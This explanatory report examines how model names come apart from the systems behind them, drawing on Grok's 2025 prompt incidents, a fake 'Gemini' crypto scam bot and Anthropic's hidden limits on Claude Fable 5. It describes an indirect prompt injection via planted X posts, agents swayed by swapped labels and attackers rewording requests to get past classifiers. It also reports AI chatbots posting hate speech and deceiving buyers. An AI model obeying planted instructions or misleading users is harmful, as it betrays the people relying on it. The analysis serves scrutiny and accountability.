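# Agent impersonation and silent model substitution: how they undermine reputation and earlier evaluations

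## What a reputation or a test result is evidence about

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight or writing code. People, companies and other programs mostly choose agents and models by name, relying on good published test results or a history of serving many customers without trouble. Agent impersonation means presenting an agent, software package or service under the name of one that someone else controls. Silent model substitution means answering requests for a named model with a different or altered model, without telling users. In both cases, the good record that people associate with the name belongs to a different system from the one they are using.

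Names can strongly influence AI agents, as they do people. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a coordinating AI agent hands parts of a job to four others, one of which has a risky goal. Labels can show the coordinating agent which of the four come from its own model family. When the researchers swapped those labels, the coordinating agent obtained the risky response nearly three times as often.

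### The layers behind a name

A name like "Claude" or "Grok" stands for a stack of things, and different people can change different parts of it.

First, somebody controls the agent. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is whoever runs a model or agent for others and can change its set-up. Sometimes one company is both, but many models reach the public through operators that had no part in training them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for establishing who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, much as number plates and a registry link cars to drivers. A new owner may leave everything else unchanged on the first day, so that every test gives the old result, and then change it the next day.

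The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, count two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently. This is a sensible convention, but it means a user can infer little about a deployment's behavior from the model's name. The usual document at this layer is the model card, in which a developer describes the training data, intended use and test results. The card is only a disclosure, and a user can't use it to check that the model now answering is the one it describes.

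The serving settings also affect the model's output. The operator picks the numerical precision of the model's calculations (lower precision costs less to run) and the sampling settings, which govern how the software chooses each next word from the model's list of probabilities. Faults in this part of the system can change the text considerably. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one on Google's TPU chips that lay entirely outside the weights. Two steps of the calculation ran at different precision and gave different results for which word was most probable, and that word was sometimes dropped from consideration.

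The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. *Augur* (2026) tested three versions of the open model Qwen3 on the same 11 cases with the same scoring code, varying only the system prompt. One version went from 0% correct under a generic prompt to 73% under the prompt that its makers use in their product. Eleven cases is a small sample, and much of the difference came from answers outside the five permitted options, so the result reflects format-following more than judgement. But software that expects one of those five options will still fail if the model gives a different answer, even a sensible one.

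Tools and the scaffold, the program around the model that decides when to use them, matter about as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on a set of test questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus from 56% to 84% on one level of difficulty. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the scaffold. The paper concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties".

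The last layer is the safeguards, which consist of filters that screen requests or answers and rules for what happens when a filter is triggered. A safeguard may block a request or pass it to another model, called a fallback. Users may or may not be told about the switch.

The configuration consists of the weights, precision, sampling settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards. An operator can run thousands of copies of one configuration at once, each with its own memory and history, so knowing the configuration is not enough to identify a single agent.

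### What a test measures and what a reputation collects

A test runs one configuration, on one set of tasks, at one time. Its result is evidence about other configurations only to the extent that there is reason to think they are similar. Reporting practices do not yet reflect this limit. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026, the US standards agency NIST describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that any paper claiming a model is well aligned should state which deployed configurations its evidence applies to.

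A certificate from an outside auditor has the same problem. Chan and colleagues describe two open questions: how someone dealing with an agent can verify that a certificate belongs to that agent, and when the agent has been running so long that the certificate's claims are outdated.

A reputation, unlike a test result, attaches to the name and builds up across every configuration that has run under it. If an operator changed an agent's model four times in a year, that year of good ratings is an average over five systems, four of which are no longer in use. The ratings are still evidence about how the controlling party handles changes, which a benchmark does not measure. An operator that has replaced its model four times without complaints has probably taken some care, which is a reason to expect care the fifth time. This inference requires that the same party is still in control and has something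 to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) shows that the second condition is doubtful where an operator can easily abandon a spoiled name and replace it.

Test results and reputations therefore predict behaviour only while the name and what lies behind it stay bound together.

### Three ways the binding breaks

An agent's instructions can change while its name stays the same. The rightful company may still control the agent, and the weights may be the ones that the testers examined, but an employee or a faulty update has changed the system prompt. An outsider can also set up a genuine model with their own instructions. Attackers can get a similar effect without touching the prompt by hiding commands in a web page or document that the agent reads. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this layer, since all of this can happen without any change to the underlying model.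 Checking the weights would therefore not reveal the problem.

When an impostor takes an agent's name, the controlling party changes, but everything else may stay the same. The impostor can rent the same model that the real agent uses, copy its manner and do honest work for months, so a good performance on a test is weak evidence that the agent is genuine. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines impersonation as an agent passing the cryptographic check for an identifier that belongs to somebody else. Everyday impersonation can be much cruder, since an impostor may only need to copy a name and a description if nobody runs a check.

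An operator can also switch the model behind an agent's name. The company and its website are still genuine, and the prompt and tools may be unchanged. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) separates three claims an operator might make about such an agent: that the model performs well, that the memory and instructions around it improve its performance, and that it behaves the same as before the switch. The first two can be true while the third is false. An agent can keep its average score but refuse different requests or make its mistakes in different places, and a customer who had built checks around the old mistakes would be worse off.

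A safeguard can change the instructions by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, or change the model by handing the request to a smaller one. Users may be unable to tell which has happened.

### Deception, accident and announced change

A silent change is any configuration change that users are not told about. It does not imply that anyone meant to mislead them, and the operator may not know about it either.

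The best-documented accident is Anthropic's. On 5 August 2025, some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two further bugs, including one in the code that selects words, arrived in the last week of August. Anthropic says that its own evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. We have only the company's word that this was an accident, though its account includes dates, percentages and code. The company's reputation suffered whether or not it was one. Willison, in *Anthropic*, a post on his blog, welcomed the detail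 and wrote that the company's reputation for serving models reliably had "taken a notable hit".

Some providers announce model substitutions. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and recorded this in its public changelog. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the switch from outside the company and then found the changelog entry. Anyone who read the changelog could test the new model. But a program that kept requesting the old name got the new model, and the old test results were no more useful to its owner than if the change had been unannounced.

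Some famous evidence of "drift" comes from comparing versions of a model that were openly different. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. This shows that "GPT-4" was never the name of one system, but it is no evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

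Deception requires that someone wanted users to believe the old description, which outputs alone rarely establish. A company that quietly lowers precision to save money and one that upgrades its servers can produce the same shift in a model's answers, and outsiders who ask may get no explanation. Whether the change was deceptive matters for blame and for the remedy, but it doesn't affect how well the old test results apply to the current model.

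### How fast old evidence loses its value

Suppose an agent has done 200 tasks and failed none. To estimate how likely a system is to keep running without failure, software engineers often model its tasks as independent trials with a fixed but unknown failure rate. The simplest starting assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Under that prior, the chance that the next task fails after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). For this agent, it is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

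Now add a 10% chance that someone has since replaced the agent with one that fails 20% of the time. The risk on the next task becomes

0.9 × 1/202 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0245,

or about 2.4%, five times as high. About four-fifths of it comes from the second term, and the second term does not depend on the length of the record. With 2,000 past successes the risk is 2.04%. With 20,000 it is 2.00%, and no longer record from before the replacement can bring it below 2%.

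Fresh evidence is far more informative. An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks has only about an 11% chance of completing ten in a row, so ten successes since the suspected replacement cut the chance that it happened from 10% to about 1.2%, and the risk of failure on the next task to 0.7%. Ten successes are this informative because the assumed replacement fails so often. One that failed 2% of the time, or only on rare and expensive tasks, would usually pass ten checks. The calculation also assumes that the same system answers every time. If a tenth of requests go to the bad system at random, as in a routing fault, ten good answers are much weaker evidence about the eleventh.

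The 10% and 20% figures are made up, and the uniform prior was chosen for convenience. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, avoid relying on a single prior by looking for the worst answer across a collection of priors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reviews related work that lets old evidence count in a new situation if there is evidence that the system is "no worse" there. Such evidence tends to be missing for an agent that may have changed.

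If there is a 2% chance of a silent change each week, the chance that the tested configuration is still running after 26 weeks is 0.98^26, or about 59%. After 34 weeks, it is about 50%.

Estimates from two studies fall on either side of 2% a week. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the network addresses to which programs send requests for a named model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first piece of its answer. Over a combined 42.8 years of observation they found 37 suspected undisclosed changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about 1.6% a week, roughly 65% of configurations would be unchanged after half a year. The rate varied widely. The hosting company Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.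 The same group's later study, the one that detected Together AI's redirection, found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 4.6% a week. At that rate only about 30% would be unchanged after six months, but this estimate is rough because it is based on eight events in three weeks.

Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these changes were. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they could not share details and two did not answer. Some changes may have been harmless, and one looked like a superficial change in how the software splits text into pieces. So 2% is a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that something changes, but it overstates the chance of a change for the worse.

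### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools come up whenever people try to hold a name and a system together.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. If the model file in use has the same hash as the file the testers examined, the two files are the same.

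Someone who reaches a model through an endpoint never sees the weights, so a dishonest operator could quote the right hash while running something else. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, is meant to prevent this. A hash also reveals changes only to the data that was hashed. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent gets access to a system only while the hash of its current tool list equals the one in its certificate, so adding a tool locks the agent out. For tools whose code is secret, however, the scheme hashes the public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing its description, and the hash would still match.

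A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the signer controlled the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since.

A signature doesn't show who holds the key. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains that on the web, a certificate authority verifies the identity of a website's owner before issuing the certificate that browsers check. Agents can use the same arrangement, but anyone who steals a key will also pass the check. A signature also doesn't show whether an agent behaves well. Otsuka and colleagues say that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity but not its content, meaning the weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next action.

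A genuine certificate also does not prove that its issuer checked what it certified. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

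## A trusted name with different instructions: Grok in 2025 and a false Gemini in 2026

The system prompt is the easiest layer behind a name to change, because it is ordinary text and an edit reaches every user as soon as the operator deploys it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had repeated trouble with prompt changes in 2025. People can use its chatbot, Grok, privately on a website or in an app, or they can tag its account on X, the social network xAI owns, and get a public reply. The X account has its own system prompt, and most of the trouble happened there.

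### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X. 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked about. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok's answer brought it up too.

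Within two days xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said the change violated its internal policies. VentureBeat found the account vague about who was responsible and about the technical details. Around the same time Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, but the company later blamed that change.

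xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change (IT-Online printed the commitment). Someone had got round the company's existing review of prompt changes, so it also promised extra checks to stop employees from doing so again. A monitoring team would work around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not mention what had happened to the staff involved.

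This was the second such incident in three months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, also lists an unauthorized prompt change in February 2025 that led to political censorship. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote at the time that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it.

### Grok in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Under the new text, Grok was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On that Friday, Musk told users they should notice a difference, according to CBS News.

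Another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. xAI later said this update had accidentally brought back "deprecated" instructions, which were no longer supposed to be in use (quoted in Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). On Tuesday the bot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting from users. xAI disabled it on X after 16 hours, but KEYT reported that people could still talk to Grok in private.

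The company's explanation changed during the week. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. Late on Friday xAI apologised and blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritise matching earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, so it added hate speech to threads that already contained it.

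xAI says it identified the lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time and checking whether the behaviour stops. This is a good way to find a cause, but xAI's statement included no results that outsiders could examine. It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the prompt. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes on his blog, argued that a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If it could do so with Grok, he wrote, then xAI had taken a looser approach to safety in the model itself. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a related point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Developers first train language models on unfiltered online text, and he thought that the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic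 part of it. The likeliest story, I think most readers of this evidence would agree, is that the weights made the behaviour possible and the prompt set it off.

According to Maginative (2025), Turkey blocked some Grok content after the bot insulted President Erdogan, and Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

### Publishing the prompt as a remedy

xAI's public prompt repository was less than two months old at the time of the July incident, and readers who looked there for the cause found the wrong text. On 10 July Willison searched the published prompts for a cause and picked out the lines about politically incorrect claims and biased media. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, including one with the phrase "not afraid to offend". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that this line did not appear anywhere in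 the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended a system that would publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

Automatic publication would prevent people from forgetting to publish prompt updates, but it might still have missed the July fault, since xAI says the old instructions came in through a change to other code. A repository can contain the current prompt file and still omit text that another part of the software adds later. To catch this kind of fault, it would have to record the full text that reaches the model.

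The published prompts do not seem to have stayed current in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, dates the last update to December 2025, even though it describes xAI as releasing prompts regularly. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page that tracks the repository, lists it as created a year ago and last changed six months ago, which fits that date. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for six months, or it may have changed them without publishing the new versions, as in July 2025. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no way to check the file on GitHub against the text on xAI's servers.

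xAI did publish some other prompts in July 2026. Users had discovered that Grok Build, its coding tool, could upload the whole directory in which they ran it, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. xAI disabled the uploads and released the program's code, including its main system prompt. This is a stronger form of disclosure, since users can build the program from that code and know which prompt their own copy sends. But xAI can still add instructions after the request arrives. Its older repository includes "prefix" prompts that the company inserts on its own servers for models that customers reach through its API, the interface for other programs.

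Among the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic also publishes the prompts of its deployed products. It has done so for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it logs changes, including four updates for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The published text leaves out the descriptions of some tools and does not apply to the API. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report helps a regulator, but users still cannot check which prompt produced an answer.

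Even an accurate and complete prompt would not list every instruction that Grok follows, because the X bot can also follow instructions in the posts it reads. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted instructions on X with a nonsense phrase. When somebody later used that phrase in a question, Grok found his posts and replied with a haiku advertising a product called Glif, as he had instructed. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, does not require a change to xAI's prompt.

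Publishing system prompts has still allowed journalists to report the 4 July change within days and Willison to show that xAI's explanation did not match its public record. Outsiders can't find such a contradiction when a company publishes nothing. However, some developers deliberately change prompts without telling users as a safeguard, so a complete public record would have drawbacks for them.

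### A false Gemini

In February 2026 the security company Malwarebytes found a website selling "Google Coin", a cryptocurrency that does not exist. Its report, *Scammers use fake "Gemini" AI chatbot to sell fake "Google Coin"* (Malwarebytes, 2026), describes a sales chatbot that introduced itself as "Gemini — your AI assistant for the Google Coin platform". Gemini is the name of Google's chatbot and the models behind it. The site copied Gemini's sparkle icon and Google's "G" logo, and displayed the logos of OpenAI, Coinbase and other companies that had no connection to it.

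The researchers asked the bot whether they would get rich by buying 100 coins. It answered that the coins, which cost $395 at the current price, would be worth $2,755 when the coin was listed on exchanges, about seven times as much. Buyers paid in Bitcoin and could not get their money back.

When asked who ran the site, the bot would not name a registered company, a regulator, a licence number, an auditor or an official email address. It dismissed concerns with general claims about transparency and "military-grade encryption", and would not accept under any circumstances that the project might be a scam. It referred harder questions to an unnamed "manager", who Malwarebytes thinks was probably a human salesperson.

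Malwarebytes does not identify the model behind the bot. It could have been an open model running on the scammers' own computer or a commercial one they rented, possibly Gemini itself. The bot's repetitive answers suggest it had strict instructions, but the researchers inferred this from its behaviour and did not see a system prompt. They do not say how many people paid. They cite an estimate from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that scammers using AI tools took about 60% of the money flowing into crypto scam wallets. That figure covers AI tools of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how common false assistants are.

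In both cases, users saw a familiar name on a system that was following instructions they didn't expect. Checking who ran the bot would not have helped Grok users in July 2025, because they were talking to the official account on X. xAI controlled the bot but failed to control its instructions. The same check would have exposed the false Gemini, because Google does not run a sales assistant on other people's cryptocurrency sites. No safeguard on Google's own prompts, such as publishing them or reviewing every change, would have affected the scammers' bot.

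The cases should also affect reputations differently. Three prompt incidents in six months are evidence of how xAI handled changes, and a customer could reasonably expect a fourth. Gemini's quality can't be judged from the Google Coin bot, though people who lost money to the bot may still trust the name less.

### Why benchmark scores gave no warning

In February 2025, Grok 3 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On the night of 9 July, a day after the MechaHitler posts, xAI released Grok 4. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on its index of general ability, compared with 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

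Those results could all be accurate, because the July fault was in the instructions of one bot on one social network. The bad prompt ran for 16 hours, so an outsider who tested the X bot once a week at a random time had about a 10% chance (16 of 168 hours) of testing it during the fault. A tester who used the API instead might never have seen the fault.

A different kind of test could have given some warning, one in which testers write system prompts that push a model towards offensive behaviour and measure how far it goes. If Bicking is right, Grok would have done worse on such a test than its competitors. Customers would then have known that a mistake in Grok's prompt could be unusually harmful, but not when xAI would make one.

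A benchmark score is even less useful for the false Gemini, because nobody outside the scam knows which model to look up. If it was a genuine Gemini model, its published scores applied to it, and they would have shown that the scammers had chosen a fluent and capable model for their sales pitch. Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do what it is asked, and this model did what the scammers asked.

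### Asking a chatbot what it is

Users cannot reliably identify a chatbot by asking its name, because a language model cannot inspect its own weights or look up who operates it. It produces a likely answer from its training, its system prompt and anything it has just read, and whoever writes the system prompt can usually decide the answer.

Soon after Grok 4's release, users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found posts about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". In another case, users asked for its opinion, and it searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. xAI fixed both problems by adding instructions to the prompt, which Willison (2025) collected along with the company's explanation. One new line told Grok not to trust outside sources about itself and to "represent the identity you already know". Grok then gave better answers about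 its name, but xAI had still arranged those answers through the prompt.

So Grok gave a false name even though it was genuine, and the fake Gemini on the Google Coin site gave the name the real one would have given. Suppose a visitor to that site thought there was a 50% chance that the bot was really Google's. Hearing it call itself Gemini shouldn't change that estimate, because an impostor told to use that name would be about as likely to give that answer as Google's Gemini.

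Asking a model about its instructions is not much better. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, for its system prompt. It refused, and when the user asked whether the prompt forbade revealing it, Grok answered yes. The answer suggested that the prompt contained such a rule, but Willison later added two other explanations. The website might have failed to display parts of the prompt properly, or Grok might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

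The name on a statement can also mislead readers. xAI posted its July apology from the Grok account, which the chatbot also uses to reply to people. Willison credited the statement to "@grok" when he quoted it, and Maginative had to explain that the posts appeared to be official. Within days, the chatbot was using the same account to tell users that "we fixed a bug", repeating the company's explanation in the first person.

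The questions worth asking are those whose answers a person can check elsewhere. Malwarebytes suggests asking which legal entity runs a platform and which regulator oversees it, then verifying the answers independently. A scammer can put a company's name in a prompt as easily as the name of a chatbot, but doesn't control a public register of companies.

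## Hidden limits and rerouting by developers: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex

xAI disowned the prompt changes behind Grok's worst answers. Developers also change what a named model does on purpose, usually to prevent misuse, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in ways that some users could not see. Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 to give weaker answers on one subject while leaving the model in place. OpenAI sent some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, at first without a notice in most of its products.

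### Two kinds of safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners who defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse, went to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with the same weights.

These safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky subjects in a conversation. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities), Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. It had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they would flag some harmless requests. For the time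 being, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus.

Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development differently. These were requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or AI chip design. The launch post did not list this subject among the areas its classifiers covered. Anthropic described the safeguard in the system card but replaced that passage two days later, so the original wording survives in copies. Willison (2026) reproduced it on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic had written that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. The safeguards would instead limit the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or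 parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which an operator can switch on for only some requests. With any of these methods, a user who asked for help with a training pipeline would still get an answer from Fable, but Anthropic would have made the model worse at that task.

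Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the passage, including an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

The share of weakened answers could be much higher than 0.03% for the affected organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). The true share could be much lower if they were unusually heavy users, or higher if there were far fewer of them. Either way, an AI laboratory can't infer much about its own requests from the average over all of Anthropic's customers.

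Some press reports merged the two kinds of safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that a researcher building an AI with Fable would silently get a less capable model, which combines the secrecy of one safeguard with the model switch of the other. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguished them. The distinction matters for detecting changes because a switch to Opus can appear in a log, but a weakening of Fable can't.

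### The objections and the reversal

The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman collected several of the complaints, including two that apply equally to a restriction users can see. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy would defeat its own purpose because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

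Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the secrecy, calling it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Willison also objected, saying he was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupts its replies. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that someone using AI to study Alzheimer's disease would find the model getting "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". Anthropic had described a much narrower target, but medical researchers could not check whether the classifier affected them, because nobody would be notified.

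On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as other flagged requests did, and programs using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reprinted the company's explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

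Anthropic also gave reasons for the restriction itself. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguard kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. These reasons still applied after the reversal, and Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

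In the revised system card's section on model welfare, Anthropic describes the hidden version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The version it launched did not increase the signs of apparent distress that the company was tracking. The section gives no figure for how much worse the answers were.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

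Suppose a rival laboratory wants Fable's help with a training pipeline, and one rewording in twenty gets past the classifier. If Anthropic announces every fallback, the laboratory needs about twenty tries on average, knows at once when one works, and can reuse that wording. If a weakened answer looks like an ordinary one, the laboratory has to judge the quality of each answer, which for training code may mean running it on expensive hardware.

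Mowshowitz makes this argument in Anthropic's defence, though he thinks the company chose wrongly. Attackers can use a notice to learn what the classifier catches. To compensate, the developer has to make the classifier catch many similar requests too, most of which come from harmless users. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false positives, which fits this account.

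Hiding a limit gives some protection, but probably less than it first appears. Fable's visible safeguards held up fairly well in Anthropic's tests. Participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. A classifier can evidently still be useful when users are notified of its action. A capable attacker can also check for hidden weakening by asking questions they already know good answers to. Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit in its system card, so the best-resourced attackers, who were the main target, knew to look for it.

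The cost falls on everybody who gets a bad answer and wonders why. Suppose that an ordinary Fable answer is poor 5% of the time and a deliberately weakened one is poor half the time. For a user whose requests trigger the limit at the overall rate of 0.03%, the chance that a given poor answer is a weakened one is

0.0003 × 0.5 / (0.0003 × 0.5 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. That user should blame ordinary error. For an engineer at an organisation where the limit affects 30% of requests, the same calculation gives 81%. The 5% and 50% are invented, but the gap between the two users doesn't depend much on them. The trouble is that neither user knows which group they are in.

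Mowshowitz expected the suspicion to spread much further than the limit itself. He argued that if a tenth or half of organisations start to worry that Claude is sabotaging them whenever machine-learning code looks odd, that is far worse than visibly switching models in ten times as many cases. Some people on social media were already confident that the true rate was well above 0.03%. Anthropic could not easily have proved them wrong, because the evidence was on its own servers.

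He also raised the strongest counterargument, that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users cannot see. Companies train their models to avoid violent or sexual content, for example, and don't tell users each time this makes an answer tamer. I don't think such training is equivalent to a hidden limit on particular requests. Training changes the weights, so a benchmark run afterwards measures the result, including whatever the training suppressed. A benchmark may not include the requests that trigger a hidden limit, and the limit can then affect a customer's real work.

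A hidden limit can also make a model seem weaker than it is. An outside researcher measuring how well public models can do AI research, which matters for safety, would have had to send Fable the kind of request the hidden limit was built to catch. A low score might have meant that the model was weak or that the safeguard had worked. Anthropic could find out which by testing Mythos, but a researcher with ordinary access could not.

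### What fallback does to test scores

A visible fallback leaves a tester much better off, but it still makes a score harder to interpret. Anthropic published results for Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards, for Fable 5 with them, and for Opus 4.8. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
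| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a compiled program) | 84–93 | not reported | 79–88 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable and Mythos score almost the same, as expected, since they share weights and the tasks seldom trigger a classifier. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable's score was much closer to Opus's than to Mythos's.

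Weighting the Mythos and Opus averages by their shares of the trials, 79.1% and 20.9%, predicts a score of 86.9%, which is 2.6 points higher than Fable's. Some of the gap may be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks. The tasks that triggered the safeguards may also have been harder than the rest, or Opus may have done worse because it took over a half-finished job from another model. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, accurate scores for two models are not enough to work out the score of a product that switches between them.

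ProgramBench tests whether a model can reconstruct a program's code from the compiled file and its documentation. Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable because Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. A buyer who credited Fable with Mythos's 84–93% because the two models had the same weights would be wrong about the product.

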